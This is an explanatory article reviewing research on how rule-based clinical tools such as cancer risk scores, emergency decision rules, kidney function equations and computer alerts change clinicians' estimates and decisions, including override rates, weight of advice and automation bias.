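# How simple rule-based tools influence clinicians' decisions

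## What a rule-based tool is and how its influence is measured

Rule-based clinical tools apply a fixed rule to facts about a patient and return a result, such as a risk score, a drug warning, or a dose already filled in on an order form. They are usually meant to change what a clinician does.

*Implementing a QCancer risk tool into general practice consultations* (Chiang, Glance and colleagues, 2015) describes simulated consultations between 15 general practitioners (GPs) in Victoria, Australia, and actors playing patients. The study gave the GPs a web page running QCancer, a published formula that turns age, risk factors and symptoms into the probability that a patient currently has each of ten cancers. One 46-year-old GP suspected a bowel problem, but the results also included ovarian cancer. "I had already fixated on the bowel stuff," he told the interviewers, adding that the tool was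 useful because it made him consider the ovary as well.

One doctor's account cannot show how much a score changes decisions in general. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, tested the same formula, without naming it, on 157 GPs in England. Each GP read 20 written descriptions of patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer, estimated the risk, and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to refer the patient urgently. They then saw QCancer's figure and could revise both answers. Where GPs became more inclined to refer, their average risk estimate rose from 12.4% to 27.5% after they saw an average QCancer figure of 31.2%. Complete reversals were rare, with 48 of 3,140 decisions changing from no referral to referral and 47 changing the other way.

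### Rules, formulas and learned models

A rule-based tool produces its output from rules or a fixed formula that people wrote down, and it does not learn while in use. A learned model gets its rules from data through machine learning. Clinical decision support includes both, and means any tool that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice at the time of a decision, with or without artificial intelligence (AI).

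QCancer is a borderline case because its weights came from the records of 2.5 million patients. It still counts as rule-based because its developers published the code, nothing in it changes with use, and the same entries always give the same answer. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, a survey of the public, instead distinguished risk calculators from AI by whether they can explain their results. In its account, a risk calculator uses simple maths and can show how it reached its figure, whereas AI learns patterns from data and cannot always give its rules.

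The same formula can give different results for the same patient, because clinicians use their judgement when they enter the symptoms. In the Australian study, the actors had rehearsed a standard history, yet the ovarian cancer risk calculated for the same case ranged from 3.2% to 33.3% between GPs. Some GPs had entered the patient's bloating as "abdominal swelling" and others as "abdominal pain".

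Protocols, the other large family, are written sets of steps for managing a clinical problem. In *Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology*, Dennstädt, Treffers and colleagues (2021) use "clinical algorithm" for much the same thing, a stepwise procedure that a person can carry out without a computer, and note that medical authors use half a dozen overlapping names for it. Their example chooses a radiotherapy dose for cancer that has spread to bone. Uncomplicated cases get a single session of 8 gray (the unit of radiation dose), and complicated ones may get several sessions, depending on life expectancy and the amount of tumour. This rule is incomplete until somebody defines "complicated". An explicit computerised protocol leaves nothing to judgement and is detailed enough for a computer to give a specific instruction for a specific patient.

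### What the tools put out

The form of a tool's output matters more to how much it influences clinicians than the medical subject it covers. The table lists the forms of output from the easiest for a clinician to disregard to the hardest.

| Output | Example | What departing from it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A number | A 31% probability of bowel cancer | Nothing; the clinician decides what the figure means |
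| A category | "Low risk" on a chest-pain score | Choosing an action that does not fit the label |
| An alert | A warning that a drug is unsafe for this patient | Dismissing it, sometimes with a typed reason |
| A pre-filled order | A dose and duration already on the form | Noticing the entry and changing it |
| A next step | An instruction to change a treatment by a stated amount | Declining it and working out an alternative |
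| A final decision | An order that the software will not accept | Finding a way round the tool, where one exists |

An override is a clinician's decision not to follow the tool's advice. A default is the option that takes effect unless the clinician changes it, such as a pre-filled order. A hard stop is an alert that blocks an order and that the clinician cannot simply dismiss.

This order is rough. Changing a default may take two keystrokes, fewer than many alerts require, but the clinician has to notice the default first, whereas an alert draws attention. Alerts also vary. In the simulated prescribing system in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), users had to respond to an alert by removing the prescription or typing a reason for keeping it, so that alert falls somewhere between a passing notice and a hard stop.

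### Computation and delivery

Discussions of these tools often confuse how a tool computes its output with how that output reaches the clinician. The computation can use a fixed rule or a learned model. Delivery includes when the output appears, how it is worded, and how easily the clinician can refuse it. Either kind of tool can interrupt a consultation with a flashing box or stay behind a menu until the clinician opens it.

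Cancer risk tools in English general practice show the difference between a tool that clinicians choose to open and one that interrupts them. With most risk calculators, a GP must already suspect cancer before opening one. Burns, Fletcher and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools*, interviewed 18 GPs whose software calculated risk automatically from symptoms, test results and other data already coded in the patient's record. It displayed a percentage on the screen whenever the risk of any of six cancers reached 2%. The software also included a symptom checker that made the same kind of calculation when GPs chose to open it. Some of the GPs likened the automatic alerts to a third party in the consultation.

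A calculator can't influence clinicians who don't use it, however accurate it is. Of the 157 GPs in the English experiment, 47 had a cancer risk calculator in their practice software, and 19 of those 47 never used it. Even in the Australian study, which was designed to try out the tool, GPs completed three consultations without using it.

Experiments need care to separate the effect of how a tool computes its advice from the effect of how it delivers it. Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, showed doctors a standard heart-risk formula and a mock-up of an AI tool in the same screen layout. They named them "Risk Calculator 1" and "Risk Calculator 2" so that doctors could not favour one because it was labelled AI. The two still differed in their output, since the formula gave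 a percentage and the mock-up gave only a risk level, and clinicians had written the mock-up's answers by hand. Douthit, Musser and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support*, studied presentation instead, comparing the 19 weeks before and after a change in how an advisory appeared in the record system. Delivery may well matter as much as computation, which later sections examine using evidence on alerts, defaults and learned models.

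### Comparing decisions with and without the tool

The most direct way to measure a tool's influence is to randomly assign who has it and when, then compare clinicians' decisions with and without it. In the Indonesian study, each of 102 doctors worked through nine written cases, three with no support and three with each of the two calculators. Random allocation spread the cases evenly across the three conditions, so neither easier cases nor more skilled doctors could make one condition look better.

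Trials in real care usually randomise whole hospitals. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* describes one such trial, COACH, which covered 5,452 patients with acute heart failure at ten Canadian hospitals. It used a stepped-wedge design, meaning that every hospital started without the tool and adopted it at a randomly chosen time. Deaths and cardiovascular admissions within 30 days fell. Two other trials of care guided by a risk score, AGRIS and UKGRIS, found no such benefit. The review attributes COACH's success partly to tying each risk level to a set course of action, including rapid follow-up after discharge. This explanation is plausible, but the trial tested the score and the follow-up together, so it cannot show what the score would have done alone.

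Total referrals can also hide a tool's influence. In the English experiment, GPs were inclined to refer in 69.3% of cases before seeing QCancer's figure and in 67.6% afterwards. But they changed their rating in 26% of cases, some towards referral and some away from it, and these changes largely cancelled out. Kostopoulou and her co-authors also suspect that asking GPs to commit to a figure first made them rely on the tool less.

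### Override rates

Outside experiments, hospitals mostly have records of what clinicians did with each alert, so the most common statistic is the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians reject. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. A high override rate can therefore mean that the rule fires at trivial risks and clinicians are right to reject its alerts, or that they are rejecting warnings of real dangers. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of one emergency department, measured only overrides, so it could not determine whether they were appropriate or what happened to the patients.

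A low override rate is also hard to interpret. It may reflect a good rule, obedient staff or an alert that is tedious to override. It doesn't prove influence, because clinicians who would have done the same thing unprompted are counted as having followed the tool. Conversely, some alerts recorded as overridden may well have changed the patient's care, since the common reasons prescribers gave for overriding drug-interaction alerts included "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust dose as recommended".

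How often clinicians act on alerts also varies with circumstances that have little to do with the rule. In *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates by Patient Race and Sex*, Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.85 million primary care alerts at a New York health system. Clinicians saw about 6.5 alerts per visit and acted on 14.65% of them. When the same clinician saw the same alert, they were less likely to act on it at follow-up and acute visits, and slightly less likely later in the working day.

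### Weight of advice

When the output is a number, a finer measure is available. Weight of advice is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a GP first puts a patient's cancer risk at 10%, the tool gives 30%, and the GP settles on 20%. The GP has moved 10 points out of a possible 20, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means the GP ignored the advice, and 1 means the GP adopted it.

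Psychologists use weight of advice widely; *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 independent samples. Most experiments have found values well below 0.5, which researchers interpret as people overrating their own opinions. Clinicians seem to move further toward the advice they receive. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) found a mean of 0.54 among the 157 English GPs. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, clinicians gave a weight of 0.44 to an algorithm's advice and 0.31 to another clinician's.

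Only 12% of answers fell between 0.4 and 0.6, close to the mean of 0.54. GPs kept their own figure in 29.0% of cases and adopted the tool's in 27.2%, so they more often chose one of the two figures than blended them.

The formula is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. Pálfi and colleagues left out 7% of answers for that reason. Someone who starts at 10%, sees advice of 12% and ends at 14% scores 2, and someone who moves away from the advice scores below zero. By convention, researchers change scores above 1 to 1 and scores below 0 to 0, as Pálfi and colleagues did for 3% of answers.

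More important clinically, the same weight can go with different decisions. England's guideline body, NICE, set its threshold for urgent cancer referral at a 3% risk. The GP who moved from 10% to 20% was above that threshold both before and after the advice. A GP who starts at 2%, sees 6% and ends at 4% also has a weight of 0.5 but has crossed the threshold. The measure also doesn't reflect whether the advice was good. A weight of 0.5 is sensible for advice from somebody no better informed than oneself, but a well-validated formula may deserve more, and a formula given the wrong symptoms deserves less.

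### Automation bias and the four cases

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. The idea began in aviation research. The original definition, quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental short cut. Automation bias leads to commission errors, in which people act on a tool's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. Complacency is the closely related failure to catch the errors of a usually reliable system. Neither problem depends on AI, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* points out that complacency can arise with any type of decision support.

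Following a tool is not in itself automation bias, since a clinician may check the advice and find it sound. Lyell and colleagues could tell the difference because their software logged whether the 120 medical students in the experiment opened a drug reference before prescribing. They also included scenarios without any alerts, in which students missed the dangerous prescription 47% of the time. Only misses above that level can count as the tool's doing. (Wrong alerts did push errors well above it, as the section on wrong rules describes.)

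A tool's advice can be right or wrong, and the clinician can follow or override it, which makes four cases. *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART) scores* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for all four. The HEART score gives 0 to 2 points for each of the five items in its name (troponin is a blood marker of heart damage), and a total below 4 marks a patient with chest pain as low risk and usually fit to go home. At six American emergency departments, 33,392 patients scored below 4. Doctors sent most of them home but overrode the score and admitted 2,101 (6.3%). The researchers counted deaths, heart attacks and procedures to reopen or bypass heart arteries within 30 days.

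| | Clinician follows the tool | Clinician refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | Good advice taken: 31,211 sent home, no event | Good advice lost: 2,061 admitted, no event |
| Tool wrong | Error passed on: 80 sent home, event followed | Error caught: 40 admitted, event followed |

Doctors overrode the score for 6.3% of the patients, and these patients had a third of the events. Some of the reasons were clear. The score adds up its items, so a patient with the highest troponin rating can still total less than 4. Doctors admitted 19 of the 21 such patients.

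These categories are less clear-cut than they look. A few patients labelled low-risk are expected to have an event, so an event does not prove the score wrong for that patient. Some admissions without an event may have prevented one. Admission also leads to tests that lead to procedures, and procedures made up 29 of the 40 events among admitted patients. Counting only deaths and heart attacks leaves 11 events among the 2,101 patients admitted and 31 among the 31,291 sent home. The rate is still about five times as high in the admitted group, but it is based on very few events.

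Sorting decisions into the four cases also requires a standard of correctness that does not come from the tool. The English referral experiment lacked one because it classed a referral decision as appropriate if it matched QCancer's own risk figure set against the 3% threshold. Appropriate decisions rose from 63% to 68% by that measure. The design could show whether GPs followed or rejected good advice, but it treated the tool as always right, so it could not show how often they would have caught a mistake.

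## Risk scores and cut-offs

A risk score usually changes a decision in two steps. It first changes the clinician's estimate of the patient's risk, and a cut-off then turns that estimate into a category with an action attached, such as urgent referral when the risk of cancer reaches 3%. A GP may accept a higher estimate and still not refer, while a patient whose score changes by a fraction of a point may get different care because it crossed the cut-off. Some tools, such as QCancer, give only a percentage, whereas one of the two calculators in the Indonesian heart-risk trial gave only a risk level.

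### How far a score moves the estimate

The experiment with 157 English GPs measured the first step and found a mean weight of advice of 0.54. Pálfi and colleagues made GPs who wanted to keep their first estimate type it in again, so keeping it took as much effort as revising it. GPs kept it in 29% of answers. Because GPs do not normally put a number on cancer risk, they began with three practice cases, with risks of 1%, 6% and 40%.

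On average, the first estimates were 16.5 percentage points away from QCancer's figure. GPs moved 10.2 points towards it and finished 6.4 points away.

The wide gaps matter most, because a score is most useful when it contradicts a mistaken first impression. Experienced GPs in the Australian simulated consultations had claimed to ignore QCancer when it conflicted with their own judgement. One psychological theory predicts the same thing. People reject views far from their own, so the shift should grow with the gap at first and then shrink. A rival account holds that a bigger gap always produces a bigger shift, though by smaller and smaller increments. Pálfi and colleagues fitted a curve that could take either shape. Leaving out a constant and a term for what the GPs had read about the formula, the result was:

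shift towards the advice = 0.78 × gap − 0.002 × gap²

The gap and the shift are both in percentage points. Each extra point of gap adds about 0.74 of a point to the shift when the gap is 10, and about 0.58 when it is 50. The shift would start to shrink only at a gap of about 195 points, and the largest possible gap is 100. So GPs gave slightly less weight to advice that was far from their own view, but they did not dismiss it.

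Each GP gave a range around every estimate, and the more confident GPs, who gave narrower ranges, changed their estimates less after seeing QCancer's figure. Seeing the figure also made GPs somewhat more confident, as the average width of the range fell from 18.5 points to 16.0.

Kostopoulou and colleagues found that explaining the formula made no detectable difference to how far GPs moved their estimates towards its figures. Half of the GPs read where the formula came from and that it distinguished patients with cancer from patients without it about 90% of the time. Of these 80 GPs, 72 said they would trust it, and the group had a better opinion of it at the end than the GPs who had read no explanation. A clinician's approval of a tool is therefore a poor guide to how much it influences them.

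The average weight in a real surgery could be higher or lower. The volunteers knew that the study concerned algorithms and may have been unusually open to them. But having to commit to a figure first probably kept their final figures further from the tool's.

### From estimate to referral

The GPs' referral decisions moved much less than their risk estimates. Kostopoulou and colleagues found that a shift of 10 percentage points in a GP's estimate was associated with a shift of only 0.16 on the five-point referral scale. GPs had overestimated the risk in 70% of their answers and underestimated it in 23%, but the odds that they would change their inclination to refer were nearly three times as high after an underestimate as after an overestimate. One GP commented that a low figure from the algorithm made little difference but a high one did. Because overestimates were common, more changes still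 went away from referral (481) than towards it (327).

The experiment left the second step to each GP. The researchers did not mention NICE's 3% threshold, and only four of the 94 GPs who wrote comments at the end brought it up. The official referral guidance consists mostly of procedures based on age and symptoms and does not state the 3% figure. Most of the GPs probably applied their own cut-offs.

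That personal cut-off appears to be fairly stable. *Determinants of physicians’ referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies by the same group, one on bowel cancer and one on cancers of the upper gut. The same 165 GPs took part in both, about a year apart. GPs who referred many patients for one kind of cancer tended to refer many for the other, but how well they distinguished patients who needed referral did not correlate between the two studies.

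The 2025 experiment examined the reasons for this readiness and whether a score overrides it. The researchers gave 200 GPs nine written cases of possible bowel cancer, three each at low, moderate and high risk. For each case, the GPs rated how likely they were to refer the patient and classed the risk as negligible, low, medium or high. They then saw QCancer's figure and could revise both answers. Referral ratings stayed the same 75% of the time and risk ratings 65%. GPs lowered their referral rating 268 times and raised it 176 times.

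After the cases, the GPs rated the benefits and harms of referral at each level of risk for the patient, for the health service or society, and for themselves or their practice. Perceived benefit to the patient was the strongest predictor of referral. Each step up the four-point benefit scale was associated with an extra 0.30 on the five-point referral scale. Benefits and harms to the health service had smaller effects, and the study detected no effect of benefits and harms to the GP or practice. GPs who thought missing a cancer much worse than referring unnecessarily also referred more. Patient benefit, health-service benefits and harms, and the seriousness of a miss still predicted referral after adjustment for the GP's own rating of the patient's risk. Seeing the algorithm's figure did not significantly weaken the influence of these values.

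A cut-off contains a judgement of the same kind. A GP who would accept 32 unnecessary referrals to find one cancer is in effect referring at a risk of 1 in 33, or about 3%, which is NICE's cut-off. In the 2025 experiment, 200 GPs stated how many unnecessary referrals they would accept. The median was 33, close to official policy, but 34 GPs would accept 90 or more, which implies a cut-off of about 1%. One of these 34 could therefore refer a patient whom a GP at the median would not, even if both accepted the same QCancer risk estimate.

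These findings are correlations, and the GPs stated their values after making their decisions, so some may have been justifying those decisions. Their answers about unnecessary referrals also did not predict who referred. Still, the results fit the earlier experiment. A percentage shown without a recommendation changes GPs' beliefs about the risk but has little effect on their willingness to act on it. Kostopoulou and colleagues suggest that an explicit recommendation would have put more pressure on GPs to conform.

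### A rule with the action attached

The Canadian CT Head Rule is a list of criteria for deciding which patients with a minor head injury need a CT scan of the brain. American hospitals do more than a million of these scans a year for minor head injuries, and fewer than 10% show anything that changes the patient's treatment.

Gimbel, Pirrallo and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of clinical decision rules, patient cost and malpractice information*, tested the rule in an online simulation with 167 emergency clinicians, 150 of them physicians. The first case was a 58-year-old woman who had slipped on ice and hit her head. The rule did not call for a scan, but 116 clinicians ordered one. The clinicians then read the rule's criteria and could change their order, and the number ordering a scan fell by about a third, to 76. Only 13 clinicians opened any of the research papers linked to the rule.

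The researchers then showed every clinician the patient's likely bill for the scan ($843) and the findings of a review of lawsuits against doctors who had not ordered one. Neither changed the numbers much. For this patient, 49 clinicians ordered a scan at every opportunity, regardless of what they had read.

The simulation ended with a second patient, a 62-year-old woman who had fallen at home and also did not need a scan under the rule. 109 clinicians ordered one, almost as many as at the start. The rule had changed their decision about the first patient but had little effect on their decision about the second.

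Gimbel and colleagues ran a randomised trial, but they did not randomise whether clinicians saw the rule. Every clinician saw it at the same point, and only whether the bill or the lawsuits came next was random. The drop from 116 to 76 is therefore a before-and-after comparison without a control group. Some clinicians may have been trying to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted, which would also explain why so many went back to scanning.

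Results in working hospitals have been less encouraging. In the essay *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine*, Morgenstern (2023), an emergency doctor, describes a 2010 trial in which six emergency departments adopted the CT Head Rule and six others carried on as before. Scanning rose from 63% to 76% of patients in the departments with the rule and from 68% to 74% in the others. The difference between the two rises could have been due to chance, but the rule was meant to reduce scanning and did not. Morgenstern blames a general belief that every patient over 65 must have a scan.

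A rule's effect also depends on what clinicians were doing before. Morgenstern cites PECARN, a rule for head injuries in children. In an American setting where doctors scanned 21% of such children, the rate fell to 15% after they adopted the rule. In an Italian setting, the rate went from 7.3% to 8.4%, which was not a statistically significant change. Doctors who already order fewer scans than a rule calls for cannot be expected to reduce scanning by following it exactly.

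### One term in a formula

Clinicians can disregard a cancer score or a scanning rule, but in American kidney care, a formula and a cut-off determined when a patient could start waiting for a transplant, and the clinician's estimate had little influence.

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up as the kidneys fail. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, patients in the United States start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls to about 20. The wait averages three to five years, so the start date is important.

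From 2009 many laboratories used an equation from a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI). *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* sets it out in full. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it reduces to:

estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if the patient is Black

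The last term came from a statistical analysis of 9,254 people from ten studies, described in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. The researchers looked for variables that predicted directly measured GFR and kept creatinine, age, sex and race. Black participants had an average GFR 15.9% higher than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex, and the equation applied that average to every Black patient.

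For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, the creatinine term is (3.6/0.9)^−1.209, or 0.187, and the age term is 0.993^55, or 0.680. Multiplying 141 by both gives an estimated GFR of 17.9. If he is recorded as Black, the equation multiplies this by 1.159, giving 20.8. The table also includes the result from CKD-EPI's 2021 equation, which has no race term and slightly different values for the other terms.

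| Equation | Estimated GFR | Below the cut-off of 20? |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, patient not Black | 17.9 | Yes |
| 2009, patient Black | 20.8 | No |
| 2021, any patient | 19.1 | Yes |

A white man could start waiting for a kidney transplant when a Black man with the same blood test result could not. At 55, a white man reached the cut-off at a creatinine of about 3.3 mg/dL, but a Black man had to be sicker, with a creatinine of about 3.7 mg/dL. If the Black man's GFR was falling by 2 points a year, the race term would have delayed him by about 16 months.

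This happened without anyone having to be persuaded. A doctor who read "20.8" on a laboratory report saw a number above 20 and had no reason to notice that a multiplier had raised it.

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the use of race in estimating kidney function, and it recommended an equation without race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, then banned the race term for transplant purposes. The ban took effect on 27 July 2022, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*.

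The ban did not help Black patients who were already on the list with a late starting date. In December 2022 the OPTN board voted to correct those dates as well. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, from 5 January 2023 hospitals had to review their lists and backdate the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed. They had until 3 January 2024 to finish the first round.

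By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports a median gain of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. That is an average of 2.4 years each, so some patients must have gained far more than the median. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then gradually fell. The rate among other candidates did not change significantly when the policy began and then fell at the same pace, which makes it more likely that the policy caused the rise. Associated Press' *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the patients who received extra time had a transplant during the study period.

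Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Some had no kidney diagnosis until their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test result to correct. For others, the earlier results were missing. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital received a correction. For 104 of the rest, staff could not find the old laboratory results that the policy required. Another 26 had already had their transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died.

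Removing the race term also reduced accuracy. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in people with diabetes, the 2021 equation slightly underestimates GFR in Black patients and slightly overestimates it in everyone else. The European laboratory federation has kept the 2009 equation but omits the race term. The review also notes that estimates based on cystatin C, another substance in the blood, do not depend on race. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools.

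### Rules against unaided judgement

Scores and cut-offs can clearly change decisions. Whether they improve decisions depends on what clinicians would have done without them, which researchers have seldom checked. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* notes that some researchers recommend comparing a rule with clinicians' judgement before it reaches patients, since a rule that adds nothing to that judgement does not merit a trial.

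Schriger, Elder and Cooper searched every research article that the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* published from 1998 to 2015 for studies comparing decision aids with physicians' judgement. JournalFeed's *Decision Aids Rarely Beat Clinical Judgment* (2017) reproduces their abstract. They found 131 prospective studies of decision aids, including single tests as well as formal rules, but only 15 made this comparison. They added six comparisons published elsewhere, and the aid did better than the physicians in two of the 21. ACEP Now's *Published Clinical Decision Aids May Lack Validation* (2018) identifies these two aids as the Canadian C-Spine Rule, for neck injuries, and a neural network for chest pain. Six aids did worse than the physicians, and the rest did about as well. The article adds that some of the similar results may be due to weak studies rather than weak aids.

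Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, searched more widely and found 31 studies, which made 46 comparisons between a rule and clinicians judging the same patients. The rule missed fewer cases of disease than the clinicians in two comparisons, about as many in 36, and more in eight. In both comparisons where it missed fewer, it did so by sending more healthy patients for tests.

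The reviewers think most of these differences arise because doctors and rules use different cut-offs. In one of their studies, 561 of 8,138 emergency patients with a suspected blood clot in the lungs had one. Doctors put the risk below 15% in 67% of the patients, and 3.0% of that group had a clot. A rule called PERC, which clears a patient only if none of its warning signs is present, cleared 24%, and 1.3% of those had a clot. By those figures, PERC would have missed about 140 fewer clots than the doctors but sent about 3,500 more patients for tests, or 25 for each extra clot found. Whether PERC is better than the doctors depends on whether missing a clot is worse than doing 25 unnecessary tests.

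The comparisons have faults that could favour either the clinicians or the rules. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to be at high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. In many of them, clinicians filled in a form that made them collect findings systematically, which may have sharpened their judgement. Some researchers may have known the patient's final diagnosis when they worked out the rule's answer, which would make the rule look more accurate. Morgenstern points out that studies also make rules look more accurate by counting patients whose diagnosis is already obvious. One study found that the San Francisco Syncope Rule, for people who have fainted, caught 89% of serious problems, but 69% after excluding patients whose problem had become clear while they were still in the emergency department.

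A larger limitation is that these studies compare the rule with the clinician, whereas in practice the clinician has the rule and can depart from it. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) covers 27 randomised trials that compared care with a rule to care without one. The results were better than the head-to-head studies would suggest. In five trials on sore throat, clinicians with a rule prescribed 14% fewer antibiotics. Rules for pneumonia also cut antibiotic use, without harm to patients, and a rule for chest pain led to earlier discharge. Rules for appendicitis and for serious infections in children showed no clear benefit. Most of the trials had weaknesses in their methods, and few reported whether patients' health improved, so the evidence that rules change decisions is stronger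 than the evidence that they improve health.

### Variation and experience

Defenders of rules can answer that a rule may be useful without beating the average doctor. A rule gives the same answer for the same entries every time, whereas clinicians' thresholds are implicit and vary "between and within clinicians", according to the 2015 review by Sanders and colleagues. If some doctors scan nearly everyone and others hardly anyone, a rule that only equals the average could still bring their scanning rates closer together.

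The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. The pooled result for antibiotics is an average, so it does not show whether doctors' decisions became more alike. The cancer experiments suggest that a score makes estimates of risk more similar, but that clinicians still differ in their willingness to act. *Ethical and legal implications of implementing risk algorithms for early detection* similarly argues that cancer tools might make decisions more consistent but do not guarantee that GPs will refer differently. A firm cut-off should reduce variation more than a percentage does if clinicians keep to it, but 49 clinicians in the CT simulation did not.

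Defenders of rules also expect them to help less experienced clinicians most. In the QCancer experiment, GPs who felt less confident about assessing possible cancer showed larger changes in their inclination to refer. But confidence is not the same as experience, and Kostopoulou and colleagues reported no significant link between GPs' years in practice and how much they changed. A comparison of the Ottawa Ankle Rules, which indicate who needs an X-ray, with trainee doctors' judgement provides a little evidence against the expectation.

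Morgenstern reports that the rules caught 89% of the fractures and the trainees 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The trainees correctly cleared 68% of the patients without a fracture, compared with 26% for the rules.

Rules may help inexperienced clinicians more as teaching material. GPs in the QCancer experiment completed their 20 cases in two sessions at least a day apart. Their first estimates, made before they saw the formula's estimate, differed from it by an average of 17.3 points in the first session and 15.7 in the second. The improvement was small, but it came without any instruction. Kostopoulou and colleagues propose using risk calculators to train new GPs. The emergency clinicians in the CT simulation, who went back to ordering scans for the second patient, had read their rule only once and had no series of cases to practise it on.

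Learning of this kind also makes it harder to compare rules with judgement. Although he is hostile to rules, Morgenstern suspects that the Ottawa Ankle Rules are now so familiar that they have become part of every doctor's judgement, and that doctors would do at least as well as the rules in a new comparison. In a large French trial from the 1990s, doctors X-rayed 79% of patients when they used the rules and 99.6% when they did not. If doctors have since absorbed the rules, a study that found no difference today would not show whether the rules had never helped or doctors had already learned them.

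## Alerts, reminders and pre-filled orders

Many alerts and reminders contain only what the clinician already knows, whereas a risk calculator usually provides new information. A doctor who prescribes a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys pass more water and salt, knows that it can disturb blood potassium levels. A reminder to check the potassium can still change what the doctor does, because it draws attention to the check when other things are competing for it. An order form with the quantity already filled in instead makes one choice take less effort than the others.

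McDonald published an early experiment with computer reminders in 1976. A computer applied 390 protocols to patients at an outpatient clinic and suggested actions to the physician, such as ordering a test or changing a treatment. The potassium check was one of these suggestions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man* (2011), a summary on a US government patient-safety website. In a crossover design, nine physicians each worked with the suggestions for part of the study and without them for the rest. They responded to 51% of the events that called for action when they had the suggestions and 22% when they did not.

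McDonald thought the physicians missed events because they had too many facts to keep track of, not because they didn't know what to do. The crossover design supports this, because the same nine physicians responded more than twice as often with prompts that taught them little. The effect also didn't depend on experience, whereas senior physicians should have gained less from the reminders if the problem had been lack of knowledge. However, the study was small, and the physicians didn't act on about half of the events even when they were shown a suggestion. Some of them may have had good reasons that the protocols did not cover.

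### The average effect

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials from hospitals and clinics, covering 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. Each trial compared an on-screen tool in the clinicians' usual record system with ordinary care. The tools raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6), or about one extra patient in every 17. The gain was 4.4 points for prescribing and about 7 points each for test ordering and documentation.

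The average describes few of the individual trials well. Gains in the top quarter of trials ranged from 10 to 62 points, a range that would include McDonald's 29-point difference. Kwan and colleagues estimated that 76% of the variation between trials was not due to chance.

Tools that made clinicians record a reason for not following the advice had effects 4.8 points larger than tools that did not. Effects were 4.4 points larger when clinicians could carry out the recommended action from within the tool. Both results fit the idea that clinicians follow advice more often when refusing takes more effort or agreeing takes less. But the comparisons were between different trials, and researchers had not randomly assigned patients to one design or the other. The estimates are also imprecise, and the 4.8-point difference could be anywhere from 0.1 to 9.6 points.

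The setting made a bigger difference than these design features. Effects were 14.7 points larger in the care of children than elsewhere, and they were also larger where few patients had been getting the recommended care beforehand. Similarly, with the head-injury rule for children, scanning fell only where doctors had been scanning a lot. But the trials varied just as much after Kwan and colleagues allowed for both factors, so a hospital cannot use these findings to predict whether its alert will be in the top quarter.

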